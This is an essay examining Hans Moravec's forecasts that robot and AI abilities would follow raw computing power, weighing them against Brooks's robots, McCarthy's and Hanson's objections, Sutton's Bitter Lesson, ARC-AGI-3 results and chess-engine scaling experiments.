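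Moravec also compared the history of computers with the fossil record. Worms with a few hundred neurons appeared more than 570 million years ago, and computers with a few hundred bits of memory appeared around 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. He continued the comparison and found that big computers grew as much in ten years as big nervous systems had in a hundred million. He concluded that engineers were re-evolving mind at ten million times the original speed. But he was comparing memory with neurons, and he granted that pairing one bit with one neuron was arbitrary. Computer memory can grow in proportion to animal nervous systems without robots acquiring any of the abilities that animals acquired as those systems grew.

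### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed the slowness of robots like the Cart on how researchers had organised their programs. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) pointed out that the Cart and Shakey, a similar robot at the research institute SRI, were painfully slow even though they used the most powerful computers available and researchers had partly arranged their surroundings to suit them. Most of the computing went into building a model of the surroundings from sensor data. The program then used this model to plan a route. Brooks thought that a complete model was impossible to get and that a robot didn't need one.

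He built his robots from layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The layers all run at once, and their parts exchange small numbers, typically of 8 or 16 bits. Engineers get one layer working on the real robot before they add the next. All the computing had to fit on board, and the batteries could supply it with about one watt for each pound the robot weighed.

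One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory collecting soda cans. It remembered nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours didn't communicate with one another internally. When the laser scanner found something shaped like a can, one behaviour drove the robot up to it. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and made the arm reach once the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when an object broke an infrared beam between the fingers. To get home, Herbert followed one set of rules for turning at doorways when its hand was empty and another when it held a can. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and completed the whole job at least once. It didn't plan paths or build maps, though observers thought it did.

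Brooks's group took the same approach to walking. Its six-legged robot Genghis, built in the late 1980s, walked over rough ground with small modules controlling each leg, and no part of the program planned the whole gait. Another robot, Toto, learned its way around offices by recording landmarks such as walls and corridors in a map spread over many small units.

Navlab, which Moravec matched with a housefly, partly supports Brooks. In the early 1980s, the first teams working on the American military's Autonomous Land Vehicle tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path along it, but their programs got the road absurdly wrong. Teams at Carnegie Mellon and the company Martin Marietta succeeded by giving the computer less to do. Their programs found the road in the camera picture and steered to stay on it, without a three-dimensional model. Faster computers helped later.

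If a robot can cross an office and fetch a can with so little computing, the lowest ratings on Moravec's scale are too high for those tasks. The ratings are also a poor guide to what a robot with a given computing speed can do. The Cart, which used a room-sized computer, stopped for ten minutes or more after every metre, while Herbert moved about among people using only the computing hardware it could carry.

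However, Herbert avoided much of the work that Moravec was trying to measure. Its laser and infrared sensors gave it distances directly, while the Cart had to calculate them from pictures. Moravec similarly pointed out that a machine as simple as a tortoise can follow a line using lights on the ground and a light sensor, but that following it with a camera from high up, in ordinary daylight, takes complicated adaptation and prediction. An insect's eyes also give it pictures, so Brooks's robots lower the ratings only for walking and for getting about with convenient sensors. They don't show how much computing it would take to match an animal's vision.

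Brooks made a much larger claim, that his approach could be extended to human intelligence with no central model or reasoning system, though he called this an empirical question. Since then, robots have gained their wider abilities mostly from large neural networks. Many of these networks turn camera images into movements without first building an explicit map, as Brooks wanted, but they need computing on the scale that Moravec expected. Neither man foresaw this combination, and in the published exchange with Hanson and others, Moravec wrote that more specialised programs seemed much superior to neural networks for controlling robots.

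### The computers in today's robots

The chip maker NVIDIA sells a computer called Jetson Thor for humanoid robots. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, gives its top speed as 2,070 trillion operations a second, using at most 130 watts. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is about 2 billion MIPS, or about twenty times Moravec's estimate for the human brain.

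The figure is for arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, whereas Moravec's typical instruction adds two ten-digit numbers. It is also a "sparse" rating, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The "dense" rating counts only the arithmetic that the chip does. The first two rows below are calculated from the number of processor cores and their clock speeds.

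| What one counts on Jetson Thor | Millions of MIPS | Place on Moravec's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, one per core per cycle | 0.04 | Between lizard and mouse |
| Graphics processor, 32-bit numbers | 8 | Monkey |
| Graphics processor, 8-bit numbers, dense | 517 | Five human brains |
| Graphics processor, 4-bit numbers, dense | 1,035 | Ten human brains |
| Graphics processor, 4-bit numbers, sparse | 2,070 | Twenty human brains |

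So one machine can rank anywhere from just above a lizard to far above a person. Moravec rated an animal by the slowest computer that could do its job, so precision that the job doesn't need shouldn't count. Neural networks often work well with 8-bit numbers, so the dense 8-bit rating is a reasonable choice. It puts the computer at five times his estimate for the human brain.

Thor, however, has only 128 gigabytes of memory, about an eight-hundredth of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec estimated for the human brain. This puts it with the mouse on the memory axis of his chart.

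Other robots' computers are in the same range. Thor is up to 7.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's previous robot computer, Orin, so Orin would manage about 276 trillion operations a second on the most generous count. Tesla rated the computer it began fitting to its cars in 2019 at 144 trillion. These are peak speeds, and real programs run slower, but even at a tenth of its peak speed, Thor would be far above the 10,000 MIPS that Moravec thought enough for almost any simple chore.

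Some of Moravec's predictions were accurate. In 2003 he predicted that within ten years there would be small vacuum cleaners, at consumer prices, that would learn their way around a home, clean while people were out and return to a dock to recharge. Shops were selling such machines in the 2010s. The lizardlike robot for general chores that he predicted for 2020 has not appeared, although robots now carry computers thousands of times faster than he thought it would need.

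eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports two robot success rates from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. On RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates a thousand realistic household activities, the best team fully completed only 12.4 per cent of tasks. Because both are simulations, moving from the laboratory to real homes can't explain the gap. Much of it may come from BEHAVIOR-1K's longer tasks. A robot that gets each step right 89.4 per cent of the time would complete nineteen steps in a row only about 12 per cent of the time.

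Real homes add further difficulties. A robotics specialist named Canberk told the television station WFTV that many robots do well in rooms they have seen before but struggle in a home with a different layout. He also said that many of the models controlling them have little effective memory, which makes jobs that span several rooms harder. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that a video of a robot doing a chore is far from proof that it can do the chore reliably and repeatedly.

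Anyone repeating Moravec's comparison today would do better to use the criteria from a 2026 assessment of robots by Epoch AI, a research group. For each task, Epoch AI looks at how often the robot succeeds, how it fails, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs, and whether it can cope with new places and objects. It leaves out the large majority of industrial robots because they follow a script or a remote operator. Nobody has scored a mouse or a lizard this way, but both find food and shelter in places they have never seen, and household robots are worst at coping with new places.

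Very small flying robots test the lower part of the scale. In 2019 researchers at Delft University of Technology sent a group of 33-gram quadcopters to explore an office building. Each carried a microcontroller running at 168 million cycles a second, which gives it roughly 200 MIPS, about twice Moravec's figure for a housefly. The quadcopters followed walls, avoided one another and flew back towards a radio beacon. That is a fair match for a fly's ability to get about indoors, so the result fits the scale well. But like Herbert, they had sensors that measured distances directly, and they couldn't feed themselves or land on a ceiling.

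### The landscape of skills

In 1991 Moravec wrote that, at least in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. In the early 1970s, programs that proved theorems or solved calculus problems did about as well as first-year college students, while programs that controlled robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had chess computers among the top hundred players in the world, but a robot that could reliably find and move the pieces was not yet possible.

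Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do these things extremely well. In his view, abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are bad at it, but before computers they had nothing better to compare themselves with. Brooks held a similar view of evolution and also concluded that researchers should start with perception and movement.

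In 1998 Moravec illustrated the idea by imagining human skills as a landscape, where a skill's height shows how hard it is for machines to match people at it. Arithmetic and memorising are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a rising flood. It had covered the lowlands fifty years earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

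AI has gained many skills in about this order. Computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In November 2026, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Household robots still fail at most chores. Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect machines to succeed at mathematics before housework.

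Theorems turned out to vary widely in difficulty, however. EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, executing about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which a brain of 100 million MIPS would get through in a second and a half. The Riemann hypothesis took another thirty years, much better methods and vastly more computing.

Machines are also gaining human abilities in an order that Moravec's picture doesn't predict. He ranked social interaction as high as hand-eye coordination, but chatbots could hold long, fluent conversations years before any robot could wash dishes. Conversation is only part of social interaction, and a chatbot doesn't have to read faces or control a body, but it is a large part. Robots have also progressed faster at locomotion than at handling objects. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, humanoid robots played soccer and boxed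 at games in Beijing in 2025, and the roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed because people want robots to do chores.

One likely reason is training data, which the picture leaves out. Programs can learn language and mathematics from the enormous amount people have written, but there is no comparable record of what hands do and feel. Companies are now making one by having people steer robot arms, often through virtual reality. Robots can also practise in simulators thousands of times faster than in the real world. But simulators get friction, soft materials and lighting slightly wrong, so a robot that does a task easily in a simulator can fail at it in a real kitchen. These errors probably matter more for gripping a wet plate than for running across a floor.

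The abilities Moravec predicted for his four generations of robots have arrived out of order for the same reason. He expected competent chores first, then learning from reward, then rehearsal in simulation, and abstract reasoning last, around 2053. Learning from reward and rehearsal in simulation are now standard ways to train robots that can't yet do the chores. He imagined asking a monkeylike robot of the 2040s why there were candles on the table, and hearing that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Thor can already run models that answer questions about pictures, and a small one starts its reply in under a fifth of a second. Such a model might not give the true reason, since it wouldn't be consulting a simulation of the robot's past actions, as Moravec's robot was to do. But this kind of conversation is already possible, while robots still can't lay the table.

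Ranking machines on a single scale from animals to people works only if a machine that matches one animal can also do what the animals below it can do. Today's machines don't fit anywhere on such a scale, because they reason better than any animal and in some fields better than most people, run about as well as a clumsy mammal, and cope with unfamiliar places worse than a mouse. Rating each skill separately would be more accurate, but then we could no longer tell from a computer's speed which animal a robot will resemble.

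In 1999 Moravec said that if his assumption was wrong, people would one day find skills that robots still lacked after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Housework is now such a skill if computing power is counted in 8-bit operations.

Moravec's defenders can reasonably reply that these computers have been in robots for only a few years, that their memory is far below his figure for a person, and that more speed still helps. Sebastian Scherer, who builds search-and-rescue robots at Carnegie Mellon, told NVIDIA, which supplies his computers, "We can only do as much as the compute available allows." He recalled that vision programs used to be too slow for a robot to act on their results.

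Poor hands and weak sensors may also explain some of the failures. But when a person steers a robot arm through a chore to record a demonstration, the arm and its cameras are evidently good enough for that chore. If the same arm then fails when its program controls it, the problem is in the program.

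## Is enough processing power the same as knowing how to build a mind?

Moravec thought that once researchers had fast computers, they would soon find the programs for intelligence. He never thought that a fast computer would become intelligent by itself. In his 1976 essay, he supported his view with an analogy from aviation. He wrote that flying with too little power for the weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", as with Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but that with enough power "anything will fly", even a shingle. Once people have a bad aeroplane, he argued, they can improve it by experience more quickly than they could work out the best design from first principles.

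In AI, the equivalent of the shingle is a brute-force program, which finds the right answer by working through a huge number of possibilities without much skill. Moravec wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that only the machines were lacking. McCarthy, commenting on the essay, called this "simply false". Each man was right about some problems. Chess programmers had a method of looking ahead through the legal moves and scoring the positions at the end, and a faster computer could look further. Nobody in 1976 had a method like that for understanding a story or recognising a friend's face, so there was no program to speed up.

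Moravec's other reason for confidence was evolution. He told Hanson that natural selection had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including all the failures, so engineers should be able to produce it too with a feasible amount of trial and error. In his 1976 essay, he explained how such a search can succeed. The number of possible designs rises exponentially with the number of parts. If each of 30 parts can take two forms, there are about a billion designs. A designer who settles ten parts at a time has to try only about 3,000, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best design. Evolution worked in stages like this, from amino acids to cells to organs.

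But a million computers that each ran one experiment a second would need about 30,000 years to run 10^18 experiments. Engineers would have to choose their experiments far better than by random mutation. Moravec thought they could, because they had already made much of the same progress as evolution and could study its results. One of McCarthy's comments supports this view: organisms apparently stayed very simple for most of evolution's two billion years, so the search for minds took only part of that time.

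Human intelligence may be weak evidence that evolution was likely to produce it, since people can only ask this question on a planet where it did. Octopuses and crows are stronger evidence, because their abilities evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask even if they hadn't. Still, evolution's success shows only that intelligence can be found, not how it works, which a programmer needs to know.

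### A program that sees slowly

McCarthy's sharpest objection was that if anyone had a brute-force method for vision, it should already work on a slow computer. He allowed the PDP-10 two days to process one picture. Moravec's own final estimate equated the visual system with 100,000 PDP-10s. Since the eye takes a tenth of a second per picture, a single PDP-10 should need only 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. McCarthy thought that skipping unnecessary operations would save even more than Moravec had assumed.

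Moravec's best reply is that research takes many trials and enough memory. At two days a picture, a PDP-10 could process only about 200 pictures a year. A picture of a million points, at eight bits each, would fill most of the PDP-10's main memory of about 9.4 million bits, leaving little room for the program or its intermediate results. In that essay, Moravec also proposed a machine made of many linked processors, and wrote that simulating it on a conventional computer would be "next to useless". The simulation would spend so much time fetching data from disks that only trivial programs could run.

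Slow demonstrations of the kind McCarthy asked for came later, on a smaller scale, when programs running at 10 MIPS found objects in a jumble in about an hour. Moravec wrote in 1998 that for anything much more elaborate, "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small".

Modern image recognition shows what each of them got right. The image-recognition program ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations per picture. A computer doing a million operations a second could finish in 10,000 seconds, which matches the time implied by Moravec's estimate. The match is a coincidence, since naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. But with the finished program and enough storage to hold it, a PDP-10 in McCarthy's laboratory could have named the object in a photograph within an afternoon.

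The laboratory could not have produced that program itself, because training ResNet-152 took about 10^19 operations, which would take more than 300,000 years at a million operations per second. McCarthy was right that an old computer can do the task with the right program, but people needed far more computing power to find that program, as Moravec argued.

McCarthy kept his view for the rest of his career. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the mental processes that the task requires. He expected a better understanding of chess to lead to programs that played at human level with far less computation. He also thought that most AI researchers believed fundamental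 new ideas were needed, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. If he was right about that, the date can't be predicted from the growth of computing power.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's historical evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. By 1990 a personal computer of that speed cost $1,000, so researchers could save little more by buying cheaper ones. The power available to a typical AI program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

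Software improved as computing power grew. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at around 10 MIPS, using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a speech program from Carnegie Mellon called Sphinx II understood a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

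By comparison, chess programs never went through the freeze in computing power, because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. In forty years the programs went from playing atrociously to beating the world champion. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, better scoring of positions and stored openings and endings, but especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

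This is reasonable evidence that slow computers held AI back, but Sphinx II also had hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers, and it used a statistical method that learned from the recordings. Moravec argues that speed made such methods practical. At 1 MIPS the best programs were small and carefully written by hand, while at 100 MIPS they had more settings than a programmer could adjust. That is plausible, but faster computers, new data and new methods arrived together, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

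### Hanson's questions

Hanson doubted that the fields in Moravec's history (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) were typical. Many AI researchers had avoided them because they thought progress there depended on computing power, and had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. If they were right, faster processors would explain progress in Moravec's examples but very little elsewhere.

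Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly, but conceded that other bottlenecks would matter if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. He thought computing power was the main limit at the time.

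Later events supported Moravec on this point. In the 1990s the main attempt to give computers common sense was Cyc, a project to build a huge knowledge base. In 2007 McCarthy still thought that programs didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Large language models now get most of their knowledge from text, through training that uses enormous amounts of computing. Once someone had invented a program that could learn this way, more computing could partly make up for the shortage of knowledge.

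Hanson also asked whether progress in AI depends on the median researcher's computer or the largest one available. Moravec said that AI researchers could rarely afford a supercomputer, and that the ones they got were hard to use. In 1992 he tried about six ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent too much time passing data to one another.

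Moravec accepted that giving all the computers to 1 per cent of the research sites would give each of those sites a hundred times the computing power, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that each site would still have ten times the power it started with, a lead of more than three years if power doubles annually.

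Moravec then worked through four ways of staffing the research. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. He also assumed that the workstation has 100 MIPS in the first year, that computing power per dollar doubles annually, and that AI with full human performance needs 100 million MIPS. The last column below is the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

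| Researchers | Workstations' worth of computing each | Year it reaches 100 million MIPS | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99 per cent of the researchers would make the hardware available six years sooner. But the ten who remained would have to make every discovery with less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec didn't believe they could, because he thought much of progress is luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

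The model has another problem that he didn't mention. All four plans spend $100 million a year on computers, so each buys the same total computing power in any given year. Since that power doubles annually, the total used by year 14 is about a sixty-fourth of the total used by year 20. If finding the program takes a fixed amount of computing, spread over many experiments, concentrating the computing power in a few machines saves no time. It helps only if the individual experiments have to be large.

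Hanson said the model needed an economic production function giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and MIPS. With that and the number of trials needed, one could calculate the best plan. He noted that if adding more workers never became less effective, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait until the hardware was cheap enough, and then hire millions of researchers on the same day.

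### Estimating the production function

Economists have since tried to estimate one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K the computing used for research, and L the amount of research labour. θ sets the overall rate, φ determines whether discoveries get easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once. F combines computing and labour, and its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to researchers by about σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing,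 but when it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. Their other model uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Computing has become cheaper, but each of these experiments has become more expensive because the AI models have grown so fast. This version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

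The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. If large experiments are essential, computing power determines how fast AI advances, much as Moravec thought. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that such a bottleneck is possible but leaves it out of its model.

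AI that can do research would change Hanson's problem, because computing power could then do research labour as well as run experiments. Whitfill and Wu cite an early case, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. In 2007 McCarthy thought an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, though the field was not yet at that stage. But if σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of artificial researchers would have to wait for experimental results.

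### Necessary and sufficient

Wlodzislaw Duch, who, like Hanson, commented on the paper, called speed "just one necessary condition". He recalled the fifth-generation computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and wrote that "not much came out of it". Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than ours, and he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain.

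That is a good argument that some large amount of computing power is necessary, at least with methods people are likely to find, but not that the same amount is sufficient. Another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, guessed that less than $6,000 of programmable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS for tasks other than chess. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was "merely" a small matter of programming. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued against forecasts based on computing power by comparing it with electrical power. The brain's 20 watts are enough for a mind, but nobody expects every 20-watt computer to have one.

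Even a single brain can have enough processing power for a task and still be unable to do it well. Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, but it manages less than a millionth of a MIPS at general calculation. A person who can recognise a face instantly needs several seconds to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, because the brain's circuits are arranged for recognising faces and can't be rearranged for arithmetic.

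Programs make a similar difference in computers. In 1976 Moravec calculated that a PDP-10 could do at most about 10^7 bits of useful computing a second by his information measure. Sharing the machine with other users left each with 10^6. A moderately efficient programming language reduced this to 10^5, and an interpreter could reduce it to 10^4. In the late 1950s the IBM 704 ran both Alex Bernstein's chess program, which played very badly, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how to score positions and beat a Connecticut champion. Checkers is the easier game, but no one could have predicted from the machine's speed alone which program would play well.

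The claim that equal speed brings equal ability is nearly trivial if speed means speed at a particular task, since a computer that recognises faces as fast and as well as a person already has that ability. If speed means instructions per second, the claim is false unless the computer also has a suitable program. Moravec predicts that people with fast enough computers will soon find that program, but whether he is right depends on how they look for it.

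### Learning as a way to find the program

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best reason to expect that computing power will lead to the right programs. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that can use more computing have beaten programs built on human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case it makes sense to build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes the extra computing harder to use.

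The two general methods he means are search, which examines many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program through experience. In a government-sponsored competition in the 1970s, speech programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Vision researchers stopped using methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand, and switched to neural networks that learn their own features. Moravec used edge detectors of that older kind to estimate the computing power needed to match the retina.

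Go is the clearest test of Sutton's view against McCarthy's. Go programs were still very bad in 2007. McCarthy thought this was because programmers didn't understand how to divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how they interact, as people do. Programs later succeeded by searching on a large scale and learning from games against themselves, without anyone first having to explain how people play Go.

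Sutton's argument offers a way to realize Moravec's hope. Programmers no longer have to write down how to see, because a learning method can use computing power to work it out. But someone still has to invent a learning method that keeps improving with more computing, and Sutton chose his examples after the successful methods were known. These methods also need a great many attempts and a way to score them. A program can be scored on whether it wins a game or predicts the next word in a sentence, but it is much harder to score how well a robot has tidied a kitchen. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson has held for 70 years and asks where the set of problems suited to search and learning ends.

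### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A comparison of two systems then has to account for the range of tasks, how different the tasks are from anything each system has met, and how much built-in knowledge (priors) and experience each system needed. The more intelligent system reaches the same skill on the same tasks with less built-in knowledge and practice. A program that becomes a champion after millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent by this definition.

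Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't include raw speed. If a computer becomes twice as fast and runs the same learning program on the same examples, it acquires the same skill in half the time, but its efficiency in his sense doesn't change. Moravec's scale could therefore give two machines the same rating even if one needs a thousand times as much practice as the other. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

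Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score on each level as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and a program needs 100, the program scores 1 per cent. Computation between moves doesn't affect the score, however long it takes.

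When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. That summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto was struck that a model able to do part of another model's training by itself did so badly at games people learn easily. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

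Processors didn't become a hundred times faster in those eight months, so most of the improvement must have come from how companies built, trained and ran the models. We would need other evidence to measure how much AI gains from hardware and how much from better methods. But these results show that large, general learning systems can become efficient learners in Chollet's sense. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out rules for each game and kept track of them in its own shorthand. McCarthy had long wanted programs to represent the world in logical rules, though he expected people to design the method.

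The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much can depend on the software around a model, known as a harness. On the standard setup, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapted setup preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Because the model could use its earlier work, it scored much higher, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the result, but that goes too far, because even the standard score was eight times that of GPT-5.6.

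Help built by hand for one game is less useful. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness designed for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize described a prize-winning entry from 2026 whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. Both results fit Sutton's argument, since Astra benefited from general help, while the help that failed was knowledge of a specific game.

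More computing can also replace some experience. On the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum, because thinking longer before each move let it finish in fewer moves. The maximum setting also cost less overall, $26,000 compared with $48,000 for medium. So speed can help a machine learn efficiently if its program uses the extra thinking well.

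ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level AI. R&D World notes that the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't rely on that. It may push a cup the same way twice and break it the second time, and it can't stop to think while the cup is falling.

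## How much better does AI get when computing power doubles?

To forecast AI's abilities from the rate at which computing power doubles, one has to know how much better a program gets with each doubling. Researchers have measured this in several fields. More computing power usually helps, but the size of the gain depends on the program, how good it already is and how researchers score it.

### Old and new chess programs

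Chess has some of the best records of progress in AI. In 2021 Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for tests of old and new chess programs on old and new computers. He wrote in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that chess has an unusually long history and a consistent measure of performance, though it isn't the field most relevant to future AI.

That measure is the Elo rating, which depends on a player's results against rated opponents. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score 91 per cent.

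The year before, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke had run Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of the 2010s, on less and less computing power. It still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS, the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used better measurements of old computers, which moved the date to about 1997, so the true requirement is probably a few times higher than 68 MIPS. Even so, Deep Blue's speed is a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to play like Kasparov, though Moravec had used it to support his estimate for the brain.

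To measure how much doubling the thinking time helps, Hippke had Stockfish 8 play against a copy with half as much time. He ran twelve such matches, halving both players' time from one match to the next. The table averages his results over four doublings at a time.

| Positions examined per move | Elo points gained per doubling | Expected score against a copy with half the computing |
|---|---|---|
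| 4,300 to 68,000 | 225 | 78% |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 101 | 64% |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 24 | 53% |

A doubling added about nine times as many points at the slow end as at the fast end. The gains shrink at different rates in different programs. Another strong program, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, whereas Stockfish 8 fell below 70 at around 1 million.

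Hippke then did the reverse and ran an old program on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a match between Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest. From this result he calculated that about 200 times more computing had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. Stockfish 13 on the new machine was rated 1,215 points above Rebel on its original machine, so he credited hardware with 23 per cent of the progress and software with the rest.

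That split depends on which upgrade comes first. Combining Hippke's two sets of results gives rough ratings for an old and a newer program at two speeds.

| Program | 90,000 positions a move | 17.5 million positions a move | Gain from faster hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 | about 430 |

Upgrading the computer adds 274 points if done before upgrading the program, and about 430 if done after. Part of the apparent progress in software is therefore a better ability to use fast computers.

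Christiano drew a similar lesson in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He considered Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that year while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less. Judged by the level of play in 1995, hardware had improved much more than software. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 level, because extra computing can hardly bring the old program up to it.

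The reversal happens because an old program gains less from each doubling as it gets stronger. At the 1995 level, it still gains a lot, so a moderate amount of hardware makes up for poor software. At higher levels, matching a newer program takes disproportionately more hardware. Hippke found the same pattern when he varied the number of years between the programs. Hardware accounted for about half the gain over ten years, but only 22 per cent over 25.

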